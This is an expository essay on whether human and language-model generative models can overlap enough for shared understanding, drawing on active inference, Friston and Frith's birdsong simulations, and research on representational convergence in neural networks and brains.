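# Whether Human and Machine Generative Models Can Overlap Enough for Shared Understanding

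## Generative models and what it means for two of them to overlap

People and AI systems both rely on prediction. Someone reaching for a cup expects it to have a certain weight, and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by estimating which word is likely to come next. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers describe both with the same mathematical object, a generative model, which is a probability model of how what an agent can observe arises from causes it cannot observe. A person's model develops over years of living in a body, while a language model's is learned from an enormous quantity of text. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about whether such models can have enough in common for a person and a machine to understand each other, and about what having enough in common would mean.

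A woman tells a language model that her steel kettle clicked off ten minutes ago and asks whether she can pick it up by the body. The model replies that the steel may well still burn her and that she should use the handle. She writes back that the steam has stopped. The model answers that a kettle can stop steaming long before it is safe to hold, and suggests she bring her palm near the metal first. The exchange is sensible on both sides, but the model has no skin and has never been burnt, as she has, and it has only a few lines of text about the kettle she is looking at. What would the two have to share for this to count as understanding each other? It might be enough that they have the same expectations about what happens next, the same notion of heat, the ability to refer to the same kettle, or some memory of pain, or perhaps only that she doesn't get burnt.

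### Prediction and inference from one model

Write x for the observables, the variables an agent can sense or read: steam, a click, a stab of pain, a word on a screen. Write z for a latent variable, one that the agent does not observe and that explains why the observables go together. For the kettle, z is how hot the metal is. A generative model is a joint probability over both:

p(x, z) = p(x | z) p(z)

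The term p(z) is the probability of each state of the kettle before anyone looks, and p(x | z) is the probability of each observation given that state.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the kettle is either hot enough to burn or cool, and the woman gives "hot" a probability of 0.3 as she walks into the kitchen. A hot kettle shows steam 80% of the time and a cool one 2% of the time. To find the probability that she will see steam, she adds the probabilities of the two ways it could happen, 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7, and gets about 0.25. Doing this for every possible observation gives the predictive distribution p(x), which is the probability the model assigns to each observation, whatever latent variables produce it.

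Inference runs the same model backwards. If she sees steam, Bayes' rule divides the part of that 0.25 that comes from hot kettles by the full 0.25, and the probability of "hot" rises from 0.3 to about 0.94. If she sees none, it drops to 0.08, which is still high enough that she shouldn't grab the metal. She can then use her new belief to make another prediction. Suppose touching a hot kettle hurts 95% of the time and touching a cool one never does. After seeing steam, she should expect touching the kettle to hurt with a probability of about 0.9. Seeing steam predicts pain without causing it, because both depend on a latent variable, whether the kettle is hot.

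### Brains and language models

The usual reason for describing the brain this way is that an organism senses effects but needs to know their causes. When an apple produces an image on the retina, the brain has to infer the apple from the image. *Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato et al., 2023) adds a second reason. To stay alive, an animal has to keep quantities such as its body temperature within narrow limits, so it helps to predict a temperature near 37°C and treat any departure as an error. The animal can reduce the error by changing its belief or by changing the world, for instance by walking into the shade.

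They illustrate this with a simulated finger. In one run, the finger points straight up while the system believes it is horizontal. The system can only perceive, and its belief drifts to the true angle in about a hundred steps. In another run, the system has a standing preference for "horizontal" and can move the finger, so the finger swings round to match. They suggest that the connections between neurons could store the generative model, while the changing activity of neurons could carry the current beliefs. This is only a possibility, because active inference, the theory they work in, describes how an organism ought to perceive and act, and some of the theorists who use it deny that the brain represents anything at all.

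They also point out that the latent variables in an organism's model need not resemble the hidden variables in the world, which bears directly on overlap. A kettle's temperature varies continuously, but the woman may sort kettles only as safe, needing care or painful to touch, and manage perfectly well.

A language model is a generative model in a weaker sense. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the basic training. The model is trained on trillions of words, split into units called tokens, and learns to estimate the probability of each token given the ones before it. Multiplying those estimates gives a probability for any whole text, so the model has a predictive distribution by construction. (Developers then train it further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, so that it can hold a conversation rather than just complete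 text.) The training objective doesn't specify any latent variable z, such as the temperature of the kettle. If the model has latent variables, we should look for them in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) makes this link formal by treating text as the product of latent concepts and examining when a next-token predictor's activations would recover them.

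The experimental evidence comes mostly from artificial text, because researchers know what z is there. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small networks on strings from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An ideal reader of such a string would keep updating the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities make up its belief state. Shai and colleagues could read those probabilities off the networks' activations using linear regression.

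Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, repeated the exercise with six openly available language models that nobody had trained on such strings. They fed each model 20,000 letters at a time from 40 different processes, and their readouts of the belief state reached peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When they overwrote the activations with a different belief state, the model's predictions moved towards what the new belief implied. Overwriting with a random belief had no such effect. This is good evidence that the activations carry something that works like z. However, Balcells and colleagues picked the processes partly because the models could already predict them well, and they accept that the predictions might depend on some other feature from which beliefs can be read.

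*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used ordinary-looking prose instead of strings of Fs and Qs. Jerpelea had one language model write the prose while he nudged it at every token towards one of eight hidden settings, then trained a small network from scratch on the result. That network's activations tracked the ideal reader's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current setting 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal reader. So learning to predict text that resembles English can produce internal representations of latent variables, though noisy ones. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot represents something like the heat of a kettle.

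An observer can also ascribe a latent variable to a network from its behavior alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about the same uncertain fact, then tested whether a single number, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers. It predicted them well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. But that number is a latent variable in the observer's model of the machine, and may or may not correspond to anything inside the machine.

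### Four senses of overlap

"Overlap" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

In the plainest sense, two models overlap when they make the same predictions, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to the same observables. The woman and the chatbot can match in this way only over words, because those are the only observables they share. She also predicts how the metal will feel, but the chatbot has no such prediction to compare with hers. Two models can also agree about the next observation while holding different beliefs about the hidden state that produces it, and those beliefs can lead to different predictions further ahead. Shai and colleagues use a process that repeats 0, 1, then a random digit, where the hidden state is the position in that sequence. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random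 digit comes next, while one who sees "10" cannot tell which of two positions the process is in. Both give even odds for the next digit. For the digit after that, the first reader is certain of a 0, while the second should give a 1 a three in four chance.

Latent variables overlap when they are intertranslatable, meaning that some rule maps each state of one model to a state of the other and back without making the predictions worse. Celsius and Fahrenheit are intertranslatable, but a temperature in degrees and a two-way split into "burns" and "safe" are not, because the split discards information that no rule can restore. Still, if people only want to predict whether touching a piece of metal will hurt, and this depends only on which side of the split its temperature falls, someone who thinks in degrees and someone who thinks in the two categories will always agree.

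How tightly a model's predictions constrain its internal representations is partly a mathematical question. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies a class of models that includes language models. If two such models make exactly equal predictions and their representations are varied enough, a linear translation between those representations is guaranteed to exist. This guarantee fails when the predictions are only very close, by the standard measure. The second result is the more worrying one for shared understanding between people and machines, because no person and machine will ever predict exactly alike.

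Similarity structure is a looser kind of match. Two systems share it when they place the same items at the same relative distances from each other, for example with lukewarm nearer to warm than to scalding. Researchers can compare two such layouts without first matching their individual variables, and most measures of representational similarity take advantage of this. But a layout alone doesn't determine what is being represented. One person could rank mustards by strength with exactly the same spacing that another person gives to kettles ranked by temperature.

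The mustard ranking and the kettle ranking don't share the same representational content, which is what a state is about and therefore what would make it accurate or inaccurate. Millière and Buckner report that naturalistic theories of content have settled on two main conditions. The state has to carry information about the thing, and the system has to use that information in what it does next. Together, these conditions still don't explain how a state can be wrong. Suppose a state in a viewer's brain becomes active in response to both hot kettles and photographs of steaming ones. If the state is about heat, it misrepresents the photograph. But if it is about heat or pictures of heat, it is never wrong, and a state that can't be wrong hardly represents anything. The usual solution is to appeal to the state's function, meaning what evolution or learning selected it for. A matching layout isn't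 enough to establish that function, because matching layouts are easy to find almost anywhere. The system's success has to depend on the match.

Two models can also share content where their predictions differ. If the woman thinks a steel kettle is safe after five minutes and her grandmother thinks it takes thirty, they disagree, which is possible only because both are thinking about the heat of the kettle. Similarity structure can differ in places too. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears larger than cows. The blind participants were presumably still thinking about bears.

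### Shared understanding and shared experience

Shared understanding here means that two parties interpret an utterance or a situation similarly enough for what they are doing together. It comes in degrees, and how much is needed depends on the task. To make tea safely, the woman and the chatbot need to agree on little more than that the kettle is still hot and she should use the handle. If she were designing the kettle, they would need to agree about temperatures and rates of cooling. If she were writing a poem about her grandmother's kitchen, it is hard to say what they would need to agree on.

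Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, gives a reason for tying the notion to the situation in this way. What a listener has to work out depends on how far they can interrupt and how much background the parties already share. A manual has to include everything its reader needs. In the kettle exchange there is little common background, but the woman can object that the steam has stopped, and the next reply can address this. Schlangen also separates understanding as a symptom of some inner state from understanding as a signal that commits the speaker to something. "Use the handle" may be a good symptom of such a state, but it is less clear who is responsible for the advice if the handle is also hot.

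Two generative models can overlap without shared experience. *Consensus Paper* reports that many people blind from birth know that red is closer to orange than to green and can reason about what causes things to have the colours they do. They learnt this from talk, and they discuss colour successfully with people who see it.

People who feel no physical pain are a closer comparison for the kettle example. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with a genetic condition of this kind. They could sense gross differences in temperature and recognised spicy food as "hot", but they could not tell when food was hot enough to hurt them. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a five-year-old girl who used to bite her fingers without distress and stopped after adults taught her and reasoned with her. It is hard to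 tell from a case report how much of the reasoning she understood, since a child can obey a rule without grasping its point. An adult with such a condition can presumably understand "that kettle will burn you" well enough to reach for the handle, though the missing experience would matter if they tested the metal with a fingertip. These cases show that two parties can understand each other about an experience they don't share. They don't show this for a system that has only ever had text, because people with the condition also have bodies that get injured, can see the injury, and grew up among others who wince.

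Four views compete over what the woman and the chatbot would need to understand each other. Friston and Frith develop the shared-model view in *A Duet for one*, using active inference as a theory of communication. On this view, two parties understand each other when their generative models are similar enough for each to use its own to predict the other. The convergence view holds that the world supplies the common ground, because any learner that models it well enough will be driven towards much the same latent variables. On the embodied view, words like "hot" get their meaning from what heat can do to a body that has to keep itself alive, so a system with nothing at stake has at best a second-hand understanding of them. On the interpretive view, understanding is publicly observable. It depends on whether treating the other party as a rational speaker with beliefs makes good sense of what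 it says and does, and on whether that party can give adequate reasons when asked.

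## The view that understanding requires a shared model

Karl Friston and Christopher Frith, neuroscientists at University College London, reach the shared-model view through a puzzle. If the world contained only two brains, everything either of them sensed would be caused by one or the other. Each brain has to model the causes of its sensations, so the first would have to model the second. But the second would also be modelling the first, so the first would need a model of the second's model of it, then a model of the second's model of that, and so on without end. No brain could hold all these models, yet people understand each other most of the time.

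*A Duet for one* argues that two communicating brains don't need separate models of each other if they have the same design and each treats the signals it sends and receives as coming from the same process. Two people singing a hymn, for example, can manage without a theory of each other's thoughts, because knowing the hymn tells each singer both what to sing and what to expect from the other. A listener then interprets another person by working out what state the listener would have to be in to make the same sounds.

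This shows that a shared model is enough to stop the regress, but other things might stop it too. A poker player may consider what her opponent thinks she is holding, and perhaps what he thinks she believes about his hand, but she stops after a step or two and can still win. A vet can predict what a frightened dog will do without sharing the dog's model of the world. So the puzzle alone doesn't show that understanding requires a shared model.

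### Two birds and one song

Friston and Frith built two artificial songbirds to see what a pair of such brains would do. Each bird's generative model contains two copies of the Lorenz system, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz devised to show why weather is hard to predict:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − bz

At low values of the control parameter r, the three quantities settle to constant values, while at high values they keep circling without ever repeating. In this chaotic regime, two runs that begin almost identically soon diverge. The set of states that the system settles into is its attractor. In each bird, a fast copy of the system sets the pitch and loudness of the voice. A second copy, about ten times slower, adjusts the fast one's control parameter, which switches the chirping on and off and so groups the chirps into songs.

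The bird uses this one model both to sing and to listen. When listening, it infers the states of both attractors from the sound. When Friston and Frith cut the last chirps from a song, the bird's prediction error rose sharply, and it briefly "heard" a chirp that wasn't there, at about the right time but too low in pitch.

Singing was harder to get right. The bird sings by predicting the bodily sensations of singing, which its reflexes then bring about. The influence of a prediction error depends on its precision, the inverse of its variance, which is roughly the brain's confidence in that signal. Friston and Frith raised the precision of the errors that drive the vocal muscles but not the precision of hearing. The resulting song was faint, high-pitched and disordered. The bird kept hearing its own voice slightly later than predicted, and correcting the resulting errors disrupted the song.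 (People's speech suffers similarly when they hear their own voice with a delay.) Cutting the precision of hearing by a factor of e², or about seven, restored the song.

Friston and Frith call this cut sensory attenuation. Because of it, a bird can sing or listen but can't do both at once, which is how they explain why conversations have turns. The explanation is only partial, because the experimenters made the birds alternate every two seconds, and Friston and Frith acknowledge that they didn't model how anyone knows when to talk.

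They then started the two birds in random states. The birds' internal states diverged, as chaotic systems do, when the birds couldn't hear each other, but matched almost immediately when they could. By the end of its first spell of listening, the second bird could continue the song from where the first had stopped. It wasn't just repeating what it had heard, since each spell of song differed from the one before.

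This is a case of generalised synchrony, in which the state of one system lets an observer predict the state of the other. Christiaan Huygens noticed it in the seventeenth century in pendulum clocks that hung from the same beam and affected each other's motion through it. If x now stands for the whole state of one bird and y for the other's, generalised synchrony means that y = f(x) for some rule f, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same room. The two states may look nothing alike. The birds showed the strictest form, identical synchronisation, where y = x, as with two Celsius readings of the same room.

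The same internal state goes with a chirp whichever bird produces it, so the song's hidden states belong to neither bird in particular. Only the precision settings determine which bird is singing. Friston and Frith suggest that shared perspectives in general may work this way.

### Checking an interpretation from outside

A listener can't directly check what a speaker meant. Interpreters of ancient texts have the same difficulty, which they call the problem of hermeneutics. Friston and Frith (2015), in *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, propose that the listener can check indirectly, because a wrong interpretation tends to produce wrong predictions, which he can detect from what he sees and hears. Suppose a man hears his wife call "she's boiling" from the next room and thinks she means the kettle. If she then comes out and looks for a thermometer and a damp cloth, he has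 reason to reconsider.

Prediction errors can also change the model itself. To show this, Friston and Frith gave the birds different values of a parameter θ, which governs how strongly the slow attractor controls the fast one. The first bird had a θ of 0.5 and the second a θ of 1, so both followed the same slow narrative but the first expressed it in a plainer song. Each bird began each new exchange with its estimate of θ from the previous one. Over 32 one-second exchanges, the two values converged, with the first bird's moving towards the second's, and the birds' internal states synchronised.

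When the birds could not hear each other, both lost their songs by about the sixteenth exchange. They learn mostly while listening, and they heard only silence, which is what a bird with no song would predict. Even the bird that had looked like the teacher could not keep singing without its pupil.

That result shows a weakness in using prediction error to test an interpretation. Two birds that had both fallen silent would predict each other perfectly, but nobody would call that understanding. Low error is evidence of understanding only when the exchange is rich enough for a misreading to cause prediction errors.

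Even in a rich exchange, a listener can predict what she hears and still have the wrong idea. In *A Broken Duet*, Medrano and Sajid (2024) set the parameters of the Lorenz system to σ = 0.12, b = −0.6 and r = 0, which splits its butterfly-shaped attractor into two separate wings that an undisturbed trajectory can never cross between. Each wing represents one interpretation of an ambiguous word, such as "ship" or "sheep" in an unfamiliar accent. The listener hears only 0.5y + z, which leaves out x, the coordinate that would best distinguish the wings. The speaker and listener start on different wings.

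Medrano and Sajid varied two precisions, or levels of confidence, in the listener's model, one for how the internal states should evolve and one for how those states should sound. When its confidence about the sound was low, the listener reached the speaker's wing regardless of its confidence about the internal states. When its confidence about the sound was very high, it tracked the sound accurately but failed to reach the right wing, so it did not match the speaker in the latent variable behind the sound. Medrano and Sajid expect such a listener to keep registering prediction errors that it can't resolve.

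They interpret the overconfident listener as a native speaker faced with a foreign accent. However, the simulation contains no language, and the speaker gets no response from the listener. In a real conversation, she could notice the listener's confusion and clarify what she meant.

### Sharing only part of a model

Most conversations don't require both participants to have the same model throughout, as the two birds in the duet do. In *A Duet for one*, Friston and Frith say that when one person teaches another a concept, the learner should change more than the teacher. They remark that their own conversations would change Friston's concept of free energy (the quantity that active inference says organisms minimise) only a little, but Frith's a lot. They expect such exchanges to end in generalised synchrony, with each person able to predict what the other will say.

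Later work extends the idea from birdsong to language. In *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference* (Friston et al., 2020), two synthetic agents ask and answer questions, and their beliefs converge even when they start from different priors. Because both agents have the same generative model, they always interpret the questions the same way, even when they disagree about the answers.

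*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this requirement and extends the view to machines. Its example is a person locked in a large dark room who feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant. Six people spread around the same room could reach that conclusion much faster by calling out what they feel. To use one another's reports, they need the same notions of a trunk, a leg and a tail, and words for them, but not the same beliefs about where their own hands are.

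The mathematics behind this is that a generative model is a product of factors, and two agents can share some factors without sharing the rest. Write a for the animal, w for where a particular person's hands are, and o for what that person feels. If the animal and the position of the hands are independent, that person's model is

p(o, a, w) = p(o | a, w) p(a) p(w)

All six people need the variable a, while w is specific to each person. The chatbot and the woman with the kettle might likewise share a factor for how hot the metal is, even though only the woman has a factor that connects the heat to a feeling in her palm.

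This makes the view much more plausible for people and machines, but also weaker. Any two parties who can talk presumably share some factor, so the view isn't very informative until someone specifies which factors matter. The elephant example suggests that these depend on the task. Six people need to agree on how heavy the animal is if they have to lift it, but not if they only have to name it.

Friston and colleagues, in a white paper from the AI company VERSES, doubt that language models' generative models overlap enough with people's for shared understanding. They note that when researchers train a second AI to write prompts for a language model, it often produces nonsense. They conclude that language models don't use or understand English as people do, and that English may need changes before it can serve as a common language for people and machines. The nonsense prompts show that text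 can affect a language model's predictions in ways it wouldn't affect a person's. They are weaker evidence about ordinary sentences, because a model might react strangely to nonsense and still interpret "use the handle" correctly.

The shared-model view must also explain how synchrony relates to understanding, since pendulum clocks synchronise without understanding anything. Friston and colleagues answer that synchrony counts as mutual understanding when it takes place between beliefs. However, they attribute beliefs, or something like them, very broadly. A footnote in the same paper suggests that the inside of a rock, though not an agent, "knows" that its surroundings are cooler than the melting point of rock. By that standard, the clocks may have beliefs too, so the answer does not exclude them. The shared-model view needs a narrower account of representational content than active inference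 provides by itself.

### People acting together

Whether people do use one model for themselves and others is partly an empirical question. Pezzulo, Knoblich and colleagues (2026), in *A predictive processing framework for joint action and communication*, argue that they do. They propose that two people carrying a sofa through a doorway both use an agent-neutral model, which predicts what will happen to the sofa regardless of who makes it happen, rather than separate agent-specific models of what each person will do. They also claim that partners update these agent-neutral models by shaping each other's predictions, in words or otherwise, and that the models let them swap roles as they go. The birds' song, which belongs to neither bird, is a simple case of the same idea.

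Some recent evidence fits the idea that people rely on their own models when they coordinate. Putra and Kano (2026), in *Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction*, had 64 pairs take turns hitting a ball against a wall, and tracked their eyes to see where they expected it to bounce. They counted a pair as successful if it did better than the partners' solo scores would suggest. Two measures from the solo sessions were enough to classify 75% of the pairs correctly. The more important one was how similar the partners were in the accuracy with which they anticipated their own shots, and the other was how often they had to correct their gaze. (Putra and Kano picked these two after seeing which measures worked best on the same 64 pairs, so the figure is probably a little generous.)

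In the joint game, players in the successful pairs predicted their own shots more precisely than other players did, but often predicted their partner's shots less precisely. They also relied more on prior expectations than on what they had just seen. Putra and Kano suggest that partners with similar self-predictions do well because each behaves as the other implicitly expects, which is close to what Friston and Frith's argument implies.

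It is less clear that the players' models were agent-neutral, since we might expect such a model to predict the ball equally well whoever hit it. But a player also knows where she meant the ball to go, so the difference may come from her information rather than her model. Either way, the correlation is between people, who all have arms, eyes and long experience of throwing things.

### How unlike minds could come to share a model

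The most serious objection to the birdsong argument is that the simulated birds were built with the same model. Friston and Frith say in *A Duet for one* that the simulations worked only because of this shared model. The simulations show what two agents can do once they share a model, but not how a person and a machine would come to share one.

There are good reasons to expect the generative models of organisms and machines to differ. Parr, Friston and Pezzulo (2023), in *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference*, explain that different kinds of creature, and even different people, expect different sensations because they live in different places and do different things. Next-token prediction does not obviously give a chatbot anything like an animal's preference for a steady body temperature.

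This makes it risky to interpret a chatbot by asking what state one would be in oneself. A person who types "that sounds painful" has usually been hurt at some point, and a reader who applies the same model to a chatbot will infer a history that it doesn't have. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) argues that people can hardly help doing this. Almost everything that spoke fluently during human evolution had a body, so people strongly expect a speaker to have one, and learning that chatbots don't does little to change that expectation. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, people will often feel that they share a model with a machine when they don't.

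The usual reply is that interaction makes models more alike. The two birds with different values of θ learned to match, and Friston and colleagues expect any interacting agents of this kind to end up sharing at least some factors. *Small steps for mankind* (2023) extends the idea to whole groups and treats the spread of culture as people adjusting to one another's beliefs. On this view, conversation produces a common model, so the two parties don't need to start with one.

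The simulation gives this reply only modest support. The birds had the same equations, the same slow narrative and the same kind of voice, and differed in a single number. Even so, Friston and Frith needed several attempts to find a parameter that the birds could learn efficiently. A harder test would pair birds with different equations, or give one of them a sense that the other lacks. If meaning depends on having a body, as the embodied view holds, conversation might never make up for a missing sense.

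A chatbot resembles the birds in using one model to predict the user's words and to produce its own. But a bird revises its estimate of the current state as it listens, and its parameters between exchanges. A chatbot ordinarily updates its predictions as text comes in, but its parameters don't change during a conversation. It did most of its learning beforehand, from the writing of people who weren't in conversation with it. The woman with the kettle can keep learning for months how the chatbot tends to respond, so she does most of the adjusting in the short run.

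The woman may be learning a separate model of the chatbot rather than one she shares with it. Friston and Frith raise the possibility that people have several generative models and choose between them according to whom they are talking to. If so, she could develop one for the chatbot, much as the vet has one for dogs, and use it to predict the chatbot's answers and spot its mistakes. She would then understand the chatbot, in a sense, without sharing any model with it. A defender of the shared-model view could reply that she is only predicting a machine, and that mutual understanding requires both to be thinking about the same kettle. But the birds' world contains only the two birds and their song, with nothing like the kettle in it. The birds can become alike only by listening to each other, whereas a person and a language model also learn, by very different routes, about things that exist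 independently of them both.

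## The view that minds modelling the same world converge

On the convergence view, a person and a language model could come to share a model of the world without adjusting to each other, much as two people who study the same thing separately may reach similar conclusions. Both learn from the effects of one world, so latent variables that predict those effects well for one should also do so for the other.

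*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of this view. One event can produce both a photograph of a steaming kettle and the sentence "the kettle is steaming", though the two have little in common. Huh and colleagues treat images and text as projections of a single underlying reality, and conjecture that neural networks represent this reality in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

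The claim is about similarity structure. A network turns each picture or sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that locates it as a point in a high-dimensional space. Two networks are aligned to the extent that the distances between their points follow a similar pattern.

### Why capable networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect alignment. First, the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer ways there are to do them all. A network that only has to tell kettles from teapots could rely on the spout, the handle or the shine of the metal. If it also has to predict which objects will whistle, burn someone or crack when dropped, most of those shortcuts fail. Second, a larger network can represent a wider range of solutions, so if there is a best one, two large networks are more likely to find it than two small ones. Third, many internal arrangements could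 fit the same data, but training tends to favour the simple ones, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow stronger with size.

These arguments are more convincing for two networks than for a network and a person. Even if the number of possible solutions shrinks, several could remain. The argument from size works only if there is a best representation to find. What counts as simple also depends on the learner, so a representation that gradient-based training finds easily might be awkward for a brain.

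Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Events there happen one after another, and each event has exactly one picture and one description, either of which is enough to identify it. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It does this best when the inner product of two embeddings, a standard measure of their similarity, equals the following quantity plus a constant:

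log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

P(a) is how often observation a occurs, and P(a | b) is how often it occurs among the observations close to b. The expression is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that kettles make up 1% of all events but 20% of the events close to steam. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. Because every event has one picture and one description, the picture of a kettle occurs near the picture of steam exactly as often as the word "kettle" occurs near the word "steam". A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on words will therefore both arrive at about 3.

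Real text loses information about the world, because writers leave out what readers can take for granted. People who write about putting the kettle on, for example, seldom mention the steam. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof fails when observations lose information, and suggest that two networks could then align only up to a limit set by how much information their inputs share. In their own test, language models' embeddings of captions matched vision models' embeddings of the pictures better when the captions were more detailed, which fits this suggestion.

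Colour is an encouraging case. Huh and colleagues derived one layout of colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and another from language models. Both roughly matched the layout from human perception. This suggests that text alone can convey which colours are similar, as it apparently does for people blind from birth.

The original evidence for general convergence came from networks from 2024 and earlier. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training objectives and data, and found that models that did well on a standard set of visual tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They also gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its embeddings aligned with those of the vision models.

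Agreement between language and vision networks was still low, reaching only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Huh and colleagues' score measures the average share of an item's nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. With lists of ten neighbours, 0.16 would mean fewer than two in common on average. Random lists drawn from a thousand items would share only about a tenth of a neighbour, so the overlap is clearly greater than chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

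Later work has made the trend look more limited. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that the link between alignment and performance is clear only on this nearest-neighbour score, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent convergence on other measures to the size of the networks. Researchers also disagree about what the networks are converging on, as Bangachev and colleagues note. They propose that networks share a record of which objects have which attributes, so that the embedding of "kettle" is roughly a sum of embeddings for a few properties such as being metal and holding water. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, as we would expect if each network estimates the same structure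 from limited data. This also means that convergence depends partly on how often people write about something.

### Summaries that any predictor would use

The natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the physical world instead of from networks. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, explains it using a gas in a box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts with even a tiny error soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. But collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. After a short time, those three quantities contain everything that could help anyone predict the gas. This is as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a person, because it follows from how the gas behaves, not from how the observer thinks.

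The hypothesis generalises from the gas by making three claims: that most physical systems have short summaries capturing everything about them that matters at a distance, that everyday human concepts are mostly such summaries, and that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones. The gas illustrates the first claim well, but not the other two. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that when a latent variable meets certain conditions, agents with different models can translate it. How often human concepts meet those conditions is an empirical question. Wentworth also says that researchers understand much less about how a network comes to represent the structure of its surroundings than about what makes a summary natural.

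The temperature of a kettle is a good candidate for a natural abstraction. The boundary between "safe" and "too hot to hold" is a worse one, because it depends on human skin, and a system that modelled only steel and water would have no use for it. But a language model predicts the writing of people, who care a great deal about burns. The chatbot may therefore have learnt the woman's category because people are part of the world it models, even though it is not a natural way to divide up kettles.

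### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks have the same similarity structure, we should be able to translate between them without knowing which points correspond. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. Different models use unrelated coordinates, so two models' vectors for the same passage usually look no more alike than vectors for random passages.

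Their program, vec2vec, learns from two collections of vectors, one from each model. Each collection covers a million short passages, and no passage appears in both, so the program has no examples of correct translations. It is trained to meet several constraints at once. A second network, trained to spot translated vectors, must be unable to tell them from genuine ones. A vector translated into the other space and back must end up close to where it began. Translation must also preserve the distances between the vectors for different passages. When Jha and colleagues removed only the constraint on distances, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to about zero.

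To test the translations, they took each translated vector and checked which of 8,192 genuine vectors was nearest to it. Between models built on different underlying networks, the nearest was the correct one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair. Without translation it almost never was. (Models built on the same underlying network matched nearly perfectly even untranslated, so those pairs show little.)

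This is stronger evidence than two matching rankings would be. A ranking of mustards can match a ranking of kettles because one row of points looks much like another. A million vectors with hundreds of coordinates each form a very irregular shape, so vec2vec could succeed only if the irregularities in one model's space largely matched those in the other's.

The method worked less well on text further from its training data, which came from search queries and Wikipedia. On medical records, accuracy between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Between text models and CLIP, which learnt from images as well as text, it ranged from zero to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. They conjecture a universal structure only for networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data, which doesn't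 cover a chatbot and a person.

### From networks to people

All these networks learnt from material that people made or chose, such as photographs and text. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often aim for human-like systems and that the available hardware favours certain designs. Any of these influences could make networks resemble each other, just as students who learnt physics from the same textbook tend to agree with one another, whether or not they agree with someone who learnt it in a laboratory.

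*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends this view to brains by treating brain activity as a third projection of reality, alongside images and text. If brains share the representation that networks approach, then networks that are larger, are trained on more tasks or handle both images and text should match brain recordings better. These predictions are useful, but someone who doubts that people and machines converge would question the assumption that brains share that representation.

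Different people's brains seem to converge. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. They learnt an embedding space for each person from that person's scans alone, then looked for a rotation that would align two people's spaces, using photographs that only one of the two had seen. They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. When they translated one person's response to a photograph into a second person's space, the second person's own response to that photograph ranked 2.7th on average, compared with 258th by chance.

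For comparison, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used regression in the same study to map each person's scans into the embedding space of an existing network, and then matched people within that space. The correct photograph ranked between fifth and eighth on average, even when the network was a language model. So the scans must contain much of what these networks encode. But the regression was fitted to scans already paired with their embeddings, so this result is weaker evidence of a common structure than a translation learnt without pairs.

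More direct comparisons of people and language models give mixed results. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews several. One used 4.7 million judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out, and found that two AI models organised 1,854 objects much as people did. Another compared language models' word similarities with the brain's electrical responses to stories and found average correlations below 0.1, though such recordings are noisy enough to hide a closer match.

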